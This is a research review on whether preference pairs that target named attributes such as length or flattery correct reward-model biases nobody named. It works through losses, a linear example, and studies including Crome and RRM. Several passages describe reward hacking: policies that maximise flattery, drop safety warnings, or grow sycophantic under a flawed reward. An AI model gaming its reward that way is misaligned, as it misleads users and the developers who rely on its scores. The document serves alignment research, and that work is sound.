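# Can attribute-targeted preference data constrain attributes nobody has named?

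## What a targeted preference pair teaches, and the argument about unnamed attributes

Companies that build AI chat systems train them partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The companies use many such comparisons to train a separate model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. They then train the chat system, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to produce answers that score highly.

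Reward models also learn patterns that nobody wanted. If raters often pick the longer of two answers, length predicts the label, and a reward model trained on their choices will give padded answers higher scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard ranking, and found biases of this kind in all five. The models favoured or penalised length, gave lower scores to answers that admitted uncertainty, and tended to favour answers that agreed with the user even when the user was wrong.

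One remedy is to add comparisons that isolate a single attribute, meaning a property that can vary between answers, such as length, accuracy or flattery. Somebody must think of an attribute before anybody can build a pair about it, so such data seems to constrain only the attributes someone has named and leave the rest unchanged. How much of this is true depends on what a pair does to a reward model, which a short calculation shows.

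### From preference pairs to targeted pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Most reward models learn from such pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

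Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it sees as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so whatever the answers have in common cancels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a dataset therefore cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional answers if the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional.

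Ordinary pairs have the opposite problem, because their answers differ in many ways at once. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preferred answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. The label doesn't show which difference led to the preference.

A targeted pair removes most of that ambiguity. For example, a user might ask why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. One answer explains in two sentences that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature. A second gives the same explanation but restates the question first and rephrases the conclusion at the end. The two differ mainly in length, and the right label is a tie. To target flattery instead, the builder would keep the explanation unchanged and open with praise for the user's scientific mind. A language model usually writes the second answer, given an instruction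 such as "make this longer without adding information". The result is a counterfactual rewrite, a version of an answer with one attribute changed and as little else as possible.

A pair with a tie label is a neutral pair, and it needs its own loss, since neither answer is the preferred one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, average the Bradley-Terry loss over both possible orders. With Δ for the score gap, this gives

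tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ = 0. A neutral pair therefore pulls the two scores together.

### A reward model with three attributes

Suppose a reward model scores answers on accuracy, length and flattery, each measured from 0 to 1, and training on ordinary preference data has given these attributes weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy is a quality attribute, which should affect the reward. In this example, length and flattery are spurious attributes, which predict the labels in the data but should not affect the reward.

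Answer A is accurate, short and plain. Answer B flatters the user and gets half the facts wrong. Answer C has padding and a few errors, and answer D is as accurate as A but long. The table gives their scores before and after training on neutral pairs that differ only in length.

| Answer | Accuracy | Length | Flattery | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
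| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Before the correction, both B and C wrongly beat A. We then add the neutral pairs. In a linear model, each pair moves each weight in proportion to how far the two answers differ on that attribute. For the tie loss, the gradient is (σ(Δ) − ½) times the vector of differences. A length pair has the differences (0, 1, 0) and an initial score gap of 0.6, so the gradient is about 0.15 on the length weight and exactly zero on accuracy and flattery. The length weight falls and the gap narrows until both reach 0.

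C drops to 0.8 and loses to A, as it should. B still scores 1.3 and wins. More length pairs won't change that, because they provide no gradient on flattery.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general form of this result for classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph. Their loss has the same logistic shape. When edits randomise some of the shortcuts, training gives those shortcuts a weight of exactly 0, while every other shortcut keeps the weight it would have had without the edits.

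In the table, D beat B by 1.6 to 1.3 before the correction but loses by 1.0 to 1.3 after it. The original ranking was correct only because the length bias happened to offset the flattery bias. Alavi gives the exact condition for such reversals, and in simulations the theory predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases.

The worst case, however, cannot get worse as edits cover more shortcuts. An answer with no accuracy, full length and full flattery scored 1.4 at the start, higher than A, but afterwards it scores 0.8, lower than A. In Alavi's model, not every shortcut needs an edit, because it is enough for the genuine signal to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined.

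### Where the example is too simple

In the example, a finished reward model was adjusted on length pairs alone. Developers more often mix new pairs with the original data and refit the model, which can change the flattery weight. Alavi's theorem rules this out by assuming that the shortcuts are statistically independent of each other given the label, and that every training input has been edited. If the training data also includes unedited inputs, the covered weights shrink but don't reach zero.

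If length and flattery are correlated in the original data, holding the length weight at 0 also changes the flattery weight. Suppose an answer one unit more flattering is on average half a unit longer, and accuracy is unrelated to both. When length pairs hold the length weight at 0, the model uses flattery as a partial proxy for length, so the flattery weight rises by 0.6 × 0.5, from 0.8 to 1.1. If more flattering answers are instead shorter by the same amount, the weight falls to 0.5, and B only ties with A. (These figures assume least squares; the logistic loss gives somewhat different ones.) A correction for length can therefore worsen an unnamed flattery bias or nearly remove it, depending on a correlation that nobody may have checked.

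Fein and colleagues expect such shifts in real reward models, since spurious attributes there correlate with quality and with one another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines the risk that fixing one attribute redirects the pressure to others. There is less direct evidence. The developers of the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had curated their data to counter a preference for long answers. Several of these models overcorrected and penalised wordy but correct answers. All four still favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 58% of the questions they otherwise got right. These results are consistent with curation correcting one bias and leaving another in place, but without a comparison model trained on uncurated data, they cannot show whether curation affected the second bias at all.

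The other simplification is the linear model. Many reward models do end in a linear layer, as Liu and colleagues describe, with the score computed as a weighted sum of many internal features. But those features are learned, and none has to correspond to length or flattery. If a padded rewrite and a flattering rewrite shift some of the same features, training on one changes the score of the other, so a neural network can generalise beyond the attribute that its training pairs varied.

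Experiments show that training on some attributes can improve or worsen performance on others. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify texts, using examples that people had minimally edited to flip the correct label. They sorted the edits by type and tested each model on types it had not seen. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantifiers from 61% to 71%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negations from 69% to 55%. Srivastava and colleagues report a more encouraging result for reward models. Their best model outranked its baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording, none of which had been a target in training. Whether a given set of pairs will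 affect a given unnamed attribute therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the list of attributes that the pairs varied.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument about unnamed attributes combines three claims that are usually treated as one. The claims are that targeted pairs require named attributes, that they therefore cover only the attributes their designers listed, and that all other attributes therefore go uncorrected.

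1. Each targeted pair needs a named attribute at the time somebody builds it.
2. The names must come from a designer, in advance.
3. Attributes that nobody has named stay unconstrained in the trained reward model.

The first is close to true by definition. To build two answers that differ mainly in flattery, a person or a program has to specify flattery, and with a language model doing the rewriting the specification is a phrase in the instruction. (Failure examples that nobody aimed at an attribute are possible too, but they are not targeted pairs.)

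It does not follow that a designer must supply the phrase beforehand. Suppose a team trains a reward model on ordinary comparisons. A language model then reads the cases where the reward model and careful human raters disagree, and proposes that the reward model overrates praise for the user. A program builds pairs based on that proposal. The attribute had a name when the pairs were built, but no designer had listed it in advance. An automated method like this, which proposes attributes or finds failures its users did not specify, is called a discovery procedure. How well such procedures work is an empirical question, and they can miss things just as designers can, but the possibility of one is enough to show that the name need not come from a designer beforehand.

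Most published objections concern reliance on a designer's list of attributes. Srivastava and colleagues object that many methods address only "prespecified spurious factors". Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, call prior knowledge of the relevant attributes an impractical assumption in many settings. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the spurious variables a model exploits are typically unknown. Movva and colleagues argue that fixing the features beforehand limits what anyone can discover. These are reasons not to rely on a designer's foresight for the names or the corrections, but they don't show that targeted data cannot constrain unnamed attributes.

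The demand for outside help is partly justified, though. Alavi cites a proof that two causal accounts can produce identical training data and still differ on which feature is reliable. Labels alone therefore cannot settle whether flattery is a spurious attribute or something that users rightly value. That requires a further judgement, which may come from a designer, a rater, or a language model with general knowledge of what makes an answer good, and may come after the first round of training.

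The need to name an attribute in order to target it does not imply that unnamed attributes stay unconstrained. Ordinary comparisons constrain attributes without anyone naming them. Raters who never used the word "flattery" gave it a weight of 0.8, and raters who disliked flattery would have lowered that weight without naming it either. Refitting and generalisation, as described above, can also carry a correction from one attribute to another.

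Pairs about a quality attribute can also limit the damage from a spurious one. If targeted pairs on accuracy raise the accuracy weight from 1.0 to 2.0 and leave the length and flattery weights unchanged, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8. A now wins, although nobody has mentioned flattery. The flattery weight is still 0.8, so flattery will still decide between two equally accurate answers, but it no longer outweighs a half-unit difference in accuracy.

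The third claim holds only as a claim about guarantees. Alavi derives a bound on a trained model's error that covers the kinds of edit somebody has tested, but not shortcuts outside that set. A developer who has named length and accuracy may well have improved how the model handles flattery too, but has no grounds for saying so until somebody names flattery, or at least collects examples in which the model handles it badly.

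### Leaving out a flaw, leaving out a virtue

The argument also treats all unlisted attributes alike, although spurious attributes and quality attributes need different preference pairs. If the missing attribute is spurious, like flattery, the reward model continues to reward it, and neutral pairs would correct that. If it is a quality attribute, the reward model gives it too little weight, which can be corrected with pairs in which the better answer is preferred.

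In medical answers, the unnamed quality attribute might be a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, which ordinary data has given a weight of 0.4. Suppose someone builds neutral pairs on length by having a language model shorten answers, and the shortened versions drop the warning. Each pair then differs by one unit of length and one warning, and is labeled a tie. The combined gap is 0.6 for length plus 0.4 for the warning, or 1.0, and gradient descent lowers both weights equally until the gap closes. Length ends at 0.1 and the warning at −0.1. Data meant to remove a bias has taught the reward model to slightly penalize a safety warning, and someone checking only for length would not notice.

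Alavi analyses the equivalent error in classifiers, an edit that silently changes what the label depends on. In one simulation with otherwise noiseless data, a single such edit among 1,000 training points reduced accuracy on the hardest group to zero. Regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, restored some tolerance to these errors.

Even clean pairs can reduce the weight a model gives to a good attribute nobody has named. In a linear model of text classification, Joshi and He show that when edits flip the label by changing only some of the features that matter, the unedited ones appear spurious, and the classifier can do worse than one trained with no edits at all. This result applies only partly to reward models, because an attribute that both answers share cancels in a Bradley-Terry pair. A milder effect should remain after refitting, because as the weight on a named quality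 attribute grows, it accounts for more of the ordinary comparisons, which leaves less to be explained by an unnamed attribute that tends to accompany it.

Some attributes can be good or bad depending on the answer. Extra length can be padding or needed detail, so Fein and colleagues hold a reward model to a limited standard, that length should make no difference to its score when correctness is held fixed.

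Omissions of either sort do more harm once a policy trains against the reward, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, however rare it was in the comparison data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment in the Edge.org discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and some of those variables may be things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for attributes that compete for limited resources. They showed that if optimisation converges, every valued attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum.

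A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, doubts that this is obvious in general. It accepts the point where the system pushes its target variables to unusual values, but says the point may not hold where they need only reach plausible ones. Training a policy to get the highest reward it can is closer to the first case. Russell's remark fits the drug warning best, because a reward that gives no credit for a warning lets the policy drop it whenever it can use the space to earn more reward. Flattery goes to an extreme more directly, because it is part of the objective, with a weight of 0.8, and the policy learns to produce as much of it as it can.

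## Five named biases: training a reward model on a fixed list

The simplest way to use preference data against known biases is to list them and build pairs for each. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five biases: length, structure (bulleted or numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or validating their views) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They named all five before building any data. Length, structure and sycophancy had already been studied, while jargon and vagueness seem to come from their own reading of model outputs.

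### Measuring a bias with two rewrites

One way to test whether a reward model overrates jargon is to have a language model add jargon to an answer, then compare the scores of the two versions. But the language model also changes other things as it rewrites. It may fix a typo or introduce its usual phrasing, and the reward model may respond to those changes instead.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a protocol devised by Reber and colleagues that rewrites each answer twice. GPT-4o first adds jargon to the original answer, then removes the jargon from the result. The reward model scores the two rewrites but not the original. Because GPT-4o produced both, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

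How well they cancel depends on the instructions. The length instruction is to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else". The vagueness instruction is to touch on many aspects without detail, which inevitably changes the content. The appendix also prints the prompt for removing sycophancy where the prompt for removing list structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the experiment used that prompt, the structure pairs do not isolate structure.

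The team built 100 pairs for each bias and computed two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the biased version higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently

People sometimes like a list, so a good reward model should choose the biased version about as often as people do, rather than 0% or 50% of the time. It should also choose it in the same pairs. If people prefer the jargon version in 20 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in 20 different pairs, the skews match, but the model disagrees with people on 40 pairs, so miscalibration is 40%.

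Three people judged each pair. The team recruited them online, except for vagueness, where the questions concerned research on language processing and three of the authors judged the pairs. After the team dropped ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs per bias remained. The published agreement rates imply that the judges were unanimous on 57% of the vagueness pairs, but on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three judges picking at random from each pair would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the judges could also vote for a tie. Some of the measured miscalibration on length and sycophancy may therefore be noise in the human labels.

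The team tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs.

The training data partly explains these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such preferences in the data. Across the test pairs, the biases had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

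### Adding the bias to the losing answer

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the target bias. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, and the chosen answer remained the preferred one. For example, a correct explanation of why bread goes stale in the fridge would be preferred over a jargon-heavy version of an incorrect one. The team made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per bias, added some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon biases, and fine-tuned each reward model separately for each bias.

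The two answers in each pair differ in jargon and also in whatever made the loser worse to begin with, so strictly speaking these are not targeted pairs. The second difference keeps the label right even if jargon alone would not make an answer worse, but it also means that training need not stop when the reward model becomes indifferent to jargon. A neutral pair stops changing the weights once the two scores are equal, whereas here the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so the weight on the bias can pass zero and turn negative. The linear example above starts with weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.6 on length. If the padded loser is half a unit less accurate than the winner, the pair still pushes the length weight down with about two thirds of the initial force when that weight reaches zero.

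The training pairs also lack RATE's second rewrite. GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting style along with the jargon. The tests would not reveal this, because both answers in a test pair have that style.

### Results for the five biases

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average absolute gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed. The results varied considerably between biases, as the changes in percentage points show.

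| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average improvement came entirely from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often, so training against either attribute moved the models away from human preferences. This explanation fits how the pairs work, but the intervals for both rises include zero, so they may also be due to chance.

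The jargon results show that models can match the human skew and still often disagree with people on individual pairs. Fine-tuning reduced the skew from 47.5% to about 22%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Miscalibration fell by 17 points from above 50%, so it remained above 33%. Two judges who chose jargon at these rates, independently of each other, would disagree on about 34% of pairs. The models learned to choose jargon less often, but these figures don't suggest that they learned when people welcome it.

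The team also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The gains on those three were similar, and the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. This mixture left out structure and sycophancy, the two biases on which the separate corrections had gone wrong.

For each fine-tuned model, the team reports results only on the biases that its training data targeted. So the experiment does not show how the jargon pairs affected sycophancy, although test pairs for checking this existed. It also shows nothing about biases outside the five. Fein and colleagues found, for example, that reward models favour certain positions in a list of options, and that their scores vary with how closely an answer resembles the writing style of particular language models. Fine-tuning on the five biases could have strengthened or weakened either tendency without visibly changing the skew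 measurements.

### Can a correction do harm outside the list?

Concerns about targeted data predate reward models for chat systems. Around 2020, researchers tried to make text classifiers more robust by asking people to change examples just enough to flip the correct label. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported that the edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust to difficult cases.

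Joshi and He's linear model suggests why. If a text mentions two children eating and editors always flip the label by changing "eating" to "drinking", a classifier can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number of children. In the model, partial editing does worse than no editing when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal. In experiments with the number of examples held at 1,400, accuracy on text from other sources rose as the edits covered more types.

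They also found that editing had strengthened a known shortcut. Contradiction was already the most common label for sentence pairs with a negation word such as "not", and it was more common still in the edited data. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Such results carry over to reward models only in part. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite Joshi and He and reply that their rewrites target specific biases, whereas generic edits can fail for lack of diversity. That is a fair reason to expect the rewrites to affect the targeted bias, but it does not address what happens to other biases.

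*Reward Bias Substitution* tests this more directly by training a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) in an answer. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%. But on open-ended trivia questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty didn't noticeably change trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the shift.

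The proposed explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a policy penalized for length drops its hedges. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covers only one dataset, one reward model and one policy, with four runs per setting. It also used a penalty rather than preference pairs, so it shows that suppressing length can harm other attributes, but not that length pairs would do the same. The side effect appeared in confidence, which is not among the five biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

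In the linear example, such side effects depended on how the attributes were correlated. The evidence on how length and sycophancy are correlated is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so pressure towards shorter answers could favour endorsement. But Beigi and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper cites, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic. In their setting, correcting for length might also reduce sycophancy. The length penalty itself had no significant effect on sycophancy.

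The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers, as in ordinary benchmarks, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another attribute, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. This is because a policy trained on the corrected reward writes different answers from those in the test set. To tell these apart, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure both quality and the other spurious attributes in the resulting answers. The paper surveys 30 published corrections, and none was published with all of these results. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose work is not in the survey, did not train a policy. Even the recommended check needs a list of attributes, because it can rule out side effects only on those that somebody decided to measure.

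### Why lists remain common

Researchers still publish methods that start from fixed lists. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used a list with one entry, length. They had a language model write versions of an answer with the same content but a different length, and others with the same length but worse content. If changing only the length usually reversed a reward model's preference, they added the reversed pairs to the training data.

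On pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, full fine-tuning raised the reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49%. This removed a strong preference for the longer answer, but 49% is still no better than chance, and a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. Even so, the policy trained on the new reward improved. Its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 19% to 37%, and its answers were 45% shorter.

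*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) targets five features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. The method, CIRM, finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks each feature and holds them at their median values. It changes fewer than 2% of the neurons and needs no retraining. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly for both reward models tested, but accuracy fell by about one point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections for different biases may interfere with each other.

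BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, also automates the choice of which attributes to correct. It estimates which ones influence the scores most on a new dataset and corrects for those, without using data on which answers people preferred. But it can choose only among attributes that its designers defined beforehand. On a benchmark where style favours the worse answer, BiasReducer raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for fine-tuning on rewrites that varied chosen attributes.

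These methods are useful in practice because developers can measure a known bias and often correct it easily. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. A developer who knows this has no reason to wait for a method that finds every unknown bias. Their correction compares a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without a given attribute, and removes the direction in which the two differ. When applied to length, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, while average accuracy on a broad benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

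However, naming a bias does not guarantee that anyone can correct it. When Fein and colleagues applied the same technique to sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. A reward model has to tell those cases apart, and reducing agreement in general does not teach it how.

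## Naming only what should matter: Crome and its neutral pairs

A developer can list only what makes an answer good, rather than listing biases, and teach the reward model that nothing else counts. Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues developed largely at Google DeepMind and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, works this way. Nobody has to name a spurious attribute, and a language model, rather than the designers, writes a new list of quality attributes for each question.

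### How Crome builds its pairs

Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the question and both answers to generate a list of five attributes that matter for judging answers to that question. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the list is accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

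Gemini then rewrites the answers one attribute at a time, improving the worse answer or degrading the better one, with instructions to change nothing else. To degrade accuracy in the global warming answer, it wrote that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The original should rank above that version, and an improved answer should rank above the one it came from. Five attributes and two answers give up to ten of these quality pairs per question. A language model then checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. In the example, nine of the ten passed, and the rewrite meant to make the worse answer more concise failed.

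To make a neutral pair, Crome takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The two answers can be an original pair or an answer and its rewrite. In one case, two answers about the themes of a John Fletcher play appear under a question about RS232 and RS485, two serial communication standards, so neither answer is useful.

Finally, a reward model trained only on the original data predicts the label of every new pair. Crome keeps the pairs on which this prediction is off by more than 0.2, so a tie survives only if the model gives one of the answers more than a 70% chance of winning. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. With Δ for the score gap, the Bradley-Terry loss and the tie loss from the first section combine into

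loss = Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over the original pairs and the quality pairs, with Δ as the winner's score minus the loser's. The second runs over the neutral pairs, and λ, which sets their importance, is 1 in the experiments. (Srivastava and colleagues print a minus sign before the second sum. Taken literally, it would drive tied answers apart, so it is presumably a slip.)

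### What a tie on an unrelated question teaches

The three-attribute reward model from the first section gave length a weight of 0.6 and flattery a weight of 0.8. Suppose two answers about stale bread, one short and plain and the other long and flattering, are paired with a question about bus times. Neither helps, so accuracy is 0 for both, but the long, flattering answer scores 1.4 points higher. Training with the tie loss closes this gap by lowering each weight by 0.7, to −0.1 for length and 0.1 for flattery. The weights don't reach 0 because this pair constrains only their sum. If a second pair contains a long, plain answer and a short, flattering one, training on both pairs brings both weights to 0.

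Nobody named length or flattery. These pairs are neutral but not targeted, because nobody chose an attribute for the answers to differ in. The answers only have to differ in enough combinations of attributes. Training on these pairs still doesn't correct for an attribute that never varies in the data, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that Crome may not generalise to entirely new kinds of spurious attribute.

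A neural network can also satisfy the ties without losing its biases. Suppose it computes

score = relevance × (accuracy + 0.6 × length + 0.8 × flattery)

Every off-topic answer then scores 0, so the model fits every tie perfectly. Among relevant answers, it still rewards padding and flattery. The preprint's example comes close to describing this outcome. If a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, the ties train it to reward them "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". A model that learned exactly that would still score a bulleted answer above an equally good plain one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the ties reduce bias among relevant answers.

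*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, offers some evidence. It also moves answers between prompts, without listing any attributes. It combines each preference pair with four answers to two other prompts to make fourteen more pairs. In eight of them a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one, and in the other six two irrelevant answers tie. The eight pairs help because answers that won under their own prompts now also appear as losers. If winning answers tend to be long or bulleted, length and bullets then predict the label less well.

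To test this, Liu and colleagues planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They trained reward models with and without RRM, then had a language model write 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to some at random, and let each reward model pick the best. The RRM model picked answers with the phrase less often. The researchers knew about the phrase, but the method did not use that knowledge, and the answers were relevant to their prompts. This is direct evidence that preference data can weaken a bias without anyone naming it to the training procedure.

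The ties may have contributed little to that result. After an adjustment for length, a chat model trained with RRM won 52.5% of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Without the ties, the figure was 51.7%, and the version without ties scored slightly higher on a second benchmark. Most of the benefit came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

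### How well Crome works

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and an ordinary reward model, all built on Gemma-2-9B. They trained a pairwise version, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner, and a Bradley-Terry version, which scores each answer separately. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs. Chat-Hard is RewardBench's set of difficult chat comparisons.

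| Reward model | Pairwise, overall | Pairwise, Chat-Hard | Bradley-Terry, overall | Bradley-Terry, Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 63.64 | 79.14 | 58.85 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 71.05 | 83.46 | 69.15 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 72.30 | 85.46 | 65.83 |

Crome improved on RRM most in safety and reasoning, by 12.4 and 7.1 points in the pairwise version. On Chat-Hard, it scored lower than RRM in the Bradley-Terry version with Gemma and in both versions with Qwen2.5-7B.

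More data does not explain the overall gain, since RRM stayed at about 82.6% with 50% more examples. The reward model trained with Crome also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points on RewardBench, so it was not simply reproducing Gemini's judgements.

Most of Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench came from the quality pairs rather than the neutral pairs. Crome beat RRM by 5.4 points in the ablation study, and still beat it by 3.5 points when trained without any neutral pairs. The quality pairs may work as in the earlier example, where a higher accuracy weight let the accurate answer win while the flattery weight stayed the same.

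One test measured length bias on 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was at least 20 tokens shorter. The ordinary model was right on 65.3% of them, RRM on 68.6% and Crome on 83.1%. But length was sometimes a named attribute. Gemini listed conciseness for the global warming question and padded the better answer to make it less concise. That pair directly trained the reward model to penalize padding. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but it means the length result isn't a clean test of an unnamed bias.

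A chat model trained with Crome also wrote answers almost as long as those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model, averaging 3,445 characters compared with 3,572. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

### Testing changes that nobody trained on

reWordBench offers a broader test. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They added quotation marks and typing errors, paraphrased the text and renamed variables in code. One alteration exploits a quirk of RewardBench's maths questions, where correct answers always put the result in a box and incorrect ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case.

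The benchmark was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which Crome's pairwise version did better on 21 of 23 alterations. Average accuracy rose from about 64% with RRM to 73% with Crome. Most of that rise came from three jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to make a model accept harmful requests) and the swapped maths format, where Crome gained between 24 and 51 points. The average gain on the other nineteen alterations was 3 points, which includes a 31-point loss on examples where the wrong program follows the right one as unused code.

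Crome was also more accurate than RRM before any alteration. The alterations lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8% of its original value and RRM's by 21.5%. Crome is thus somewhat more robust, but much of its lead on reWordBench was already present on RewardBench.

Wu and colleagues give clearer evidence that a correction can extend beyond the changes in the training data. They trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. A paraphrase changes many small features at once, without anyone having to name them. On Chat-Hard, the average loss of accuracy from all alterations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, which makes a smaller loss easier to achieve, but accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

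### The theorem and its assumptions

The preprint also contains a theorem about unnamed spurious attributes. It concerns k quality attributes, ℓ spurious attributes and m rewritten pairs. Every attribute is either present or absent, and the true reward depends only on quality attributes, singly or in twos. With high probability,

error ≤ c · R · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

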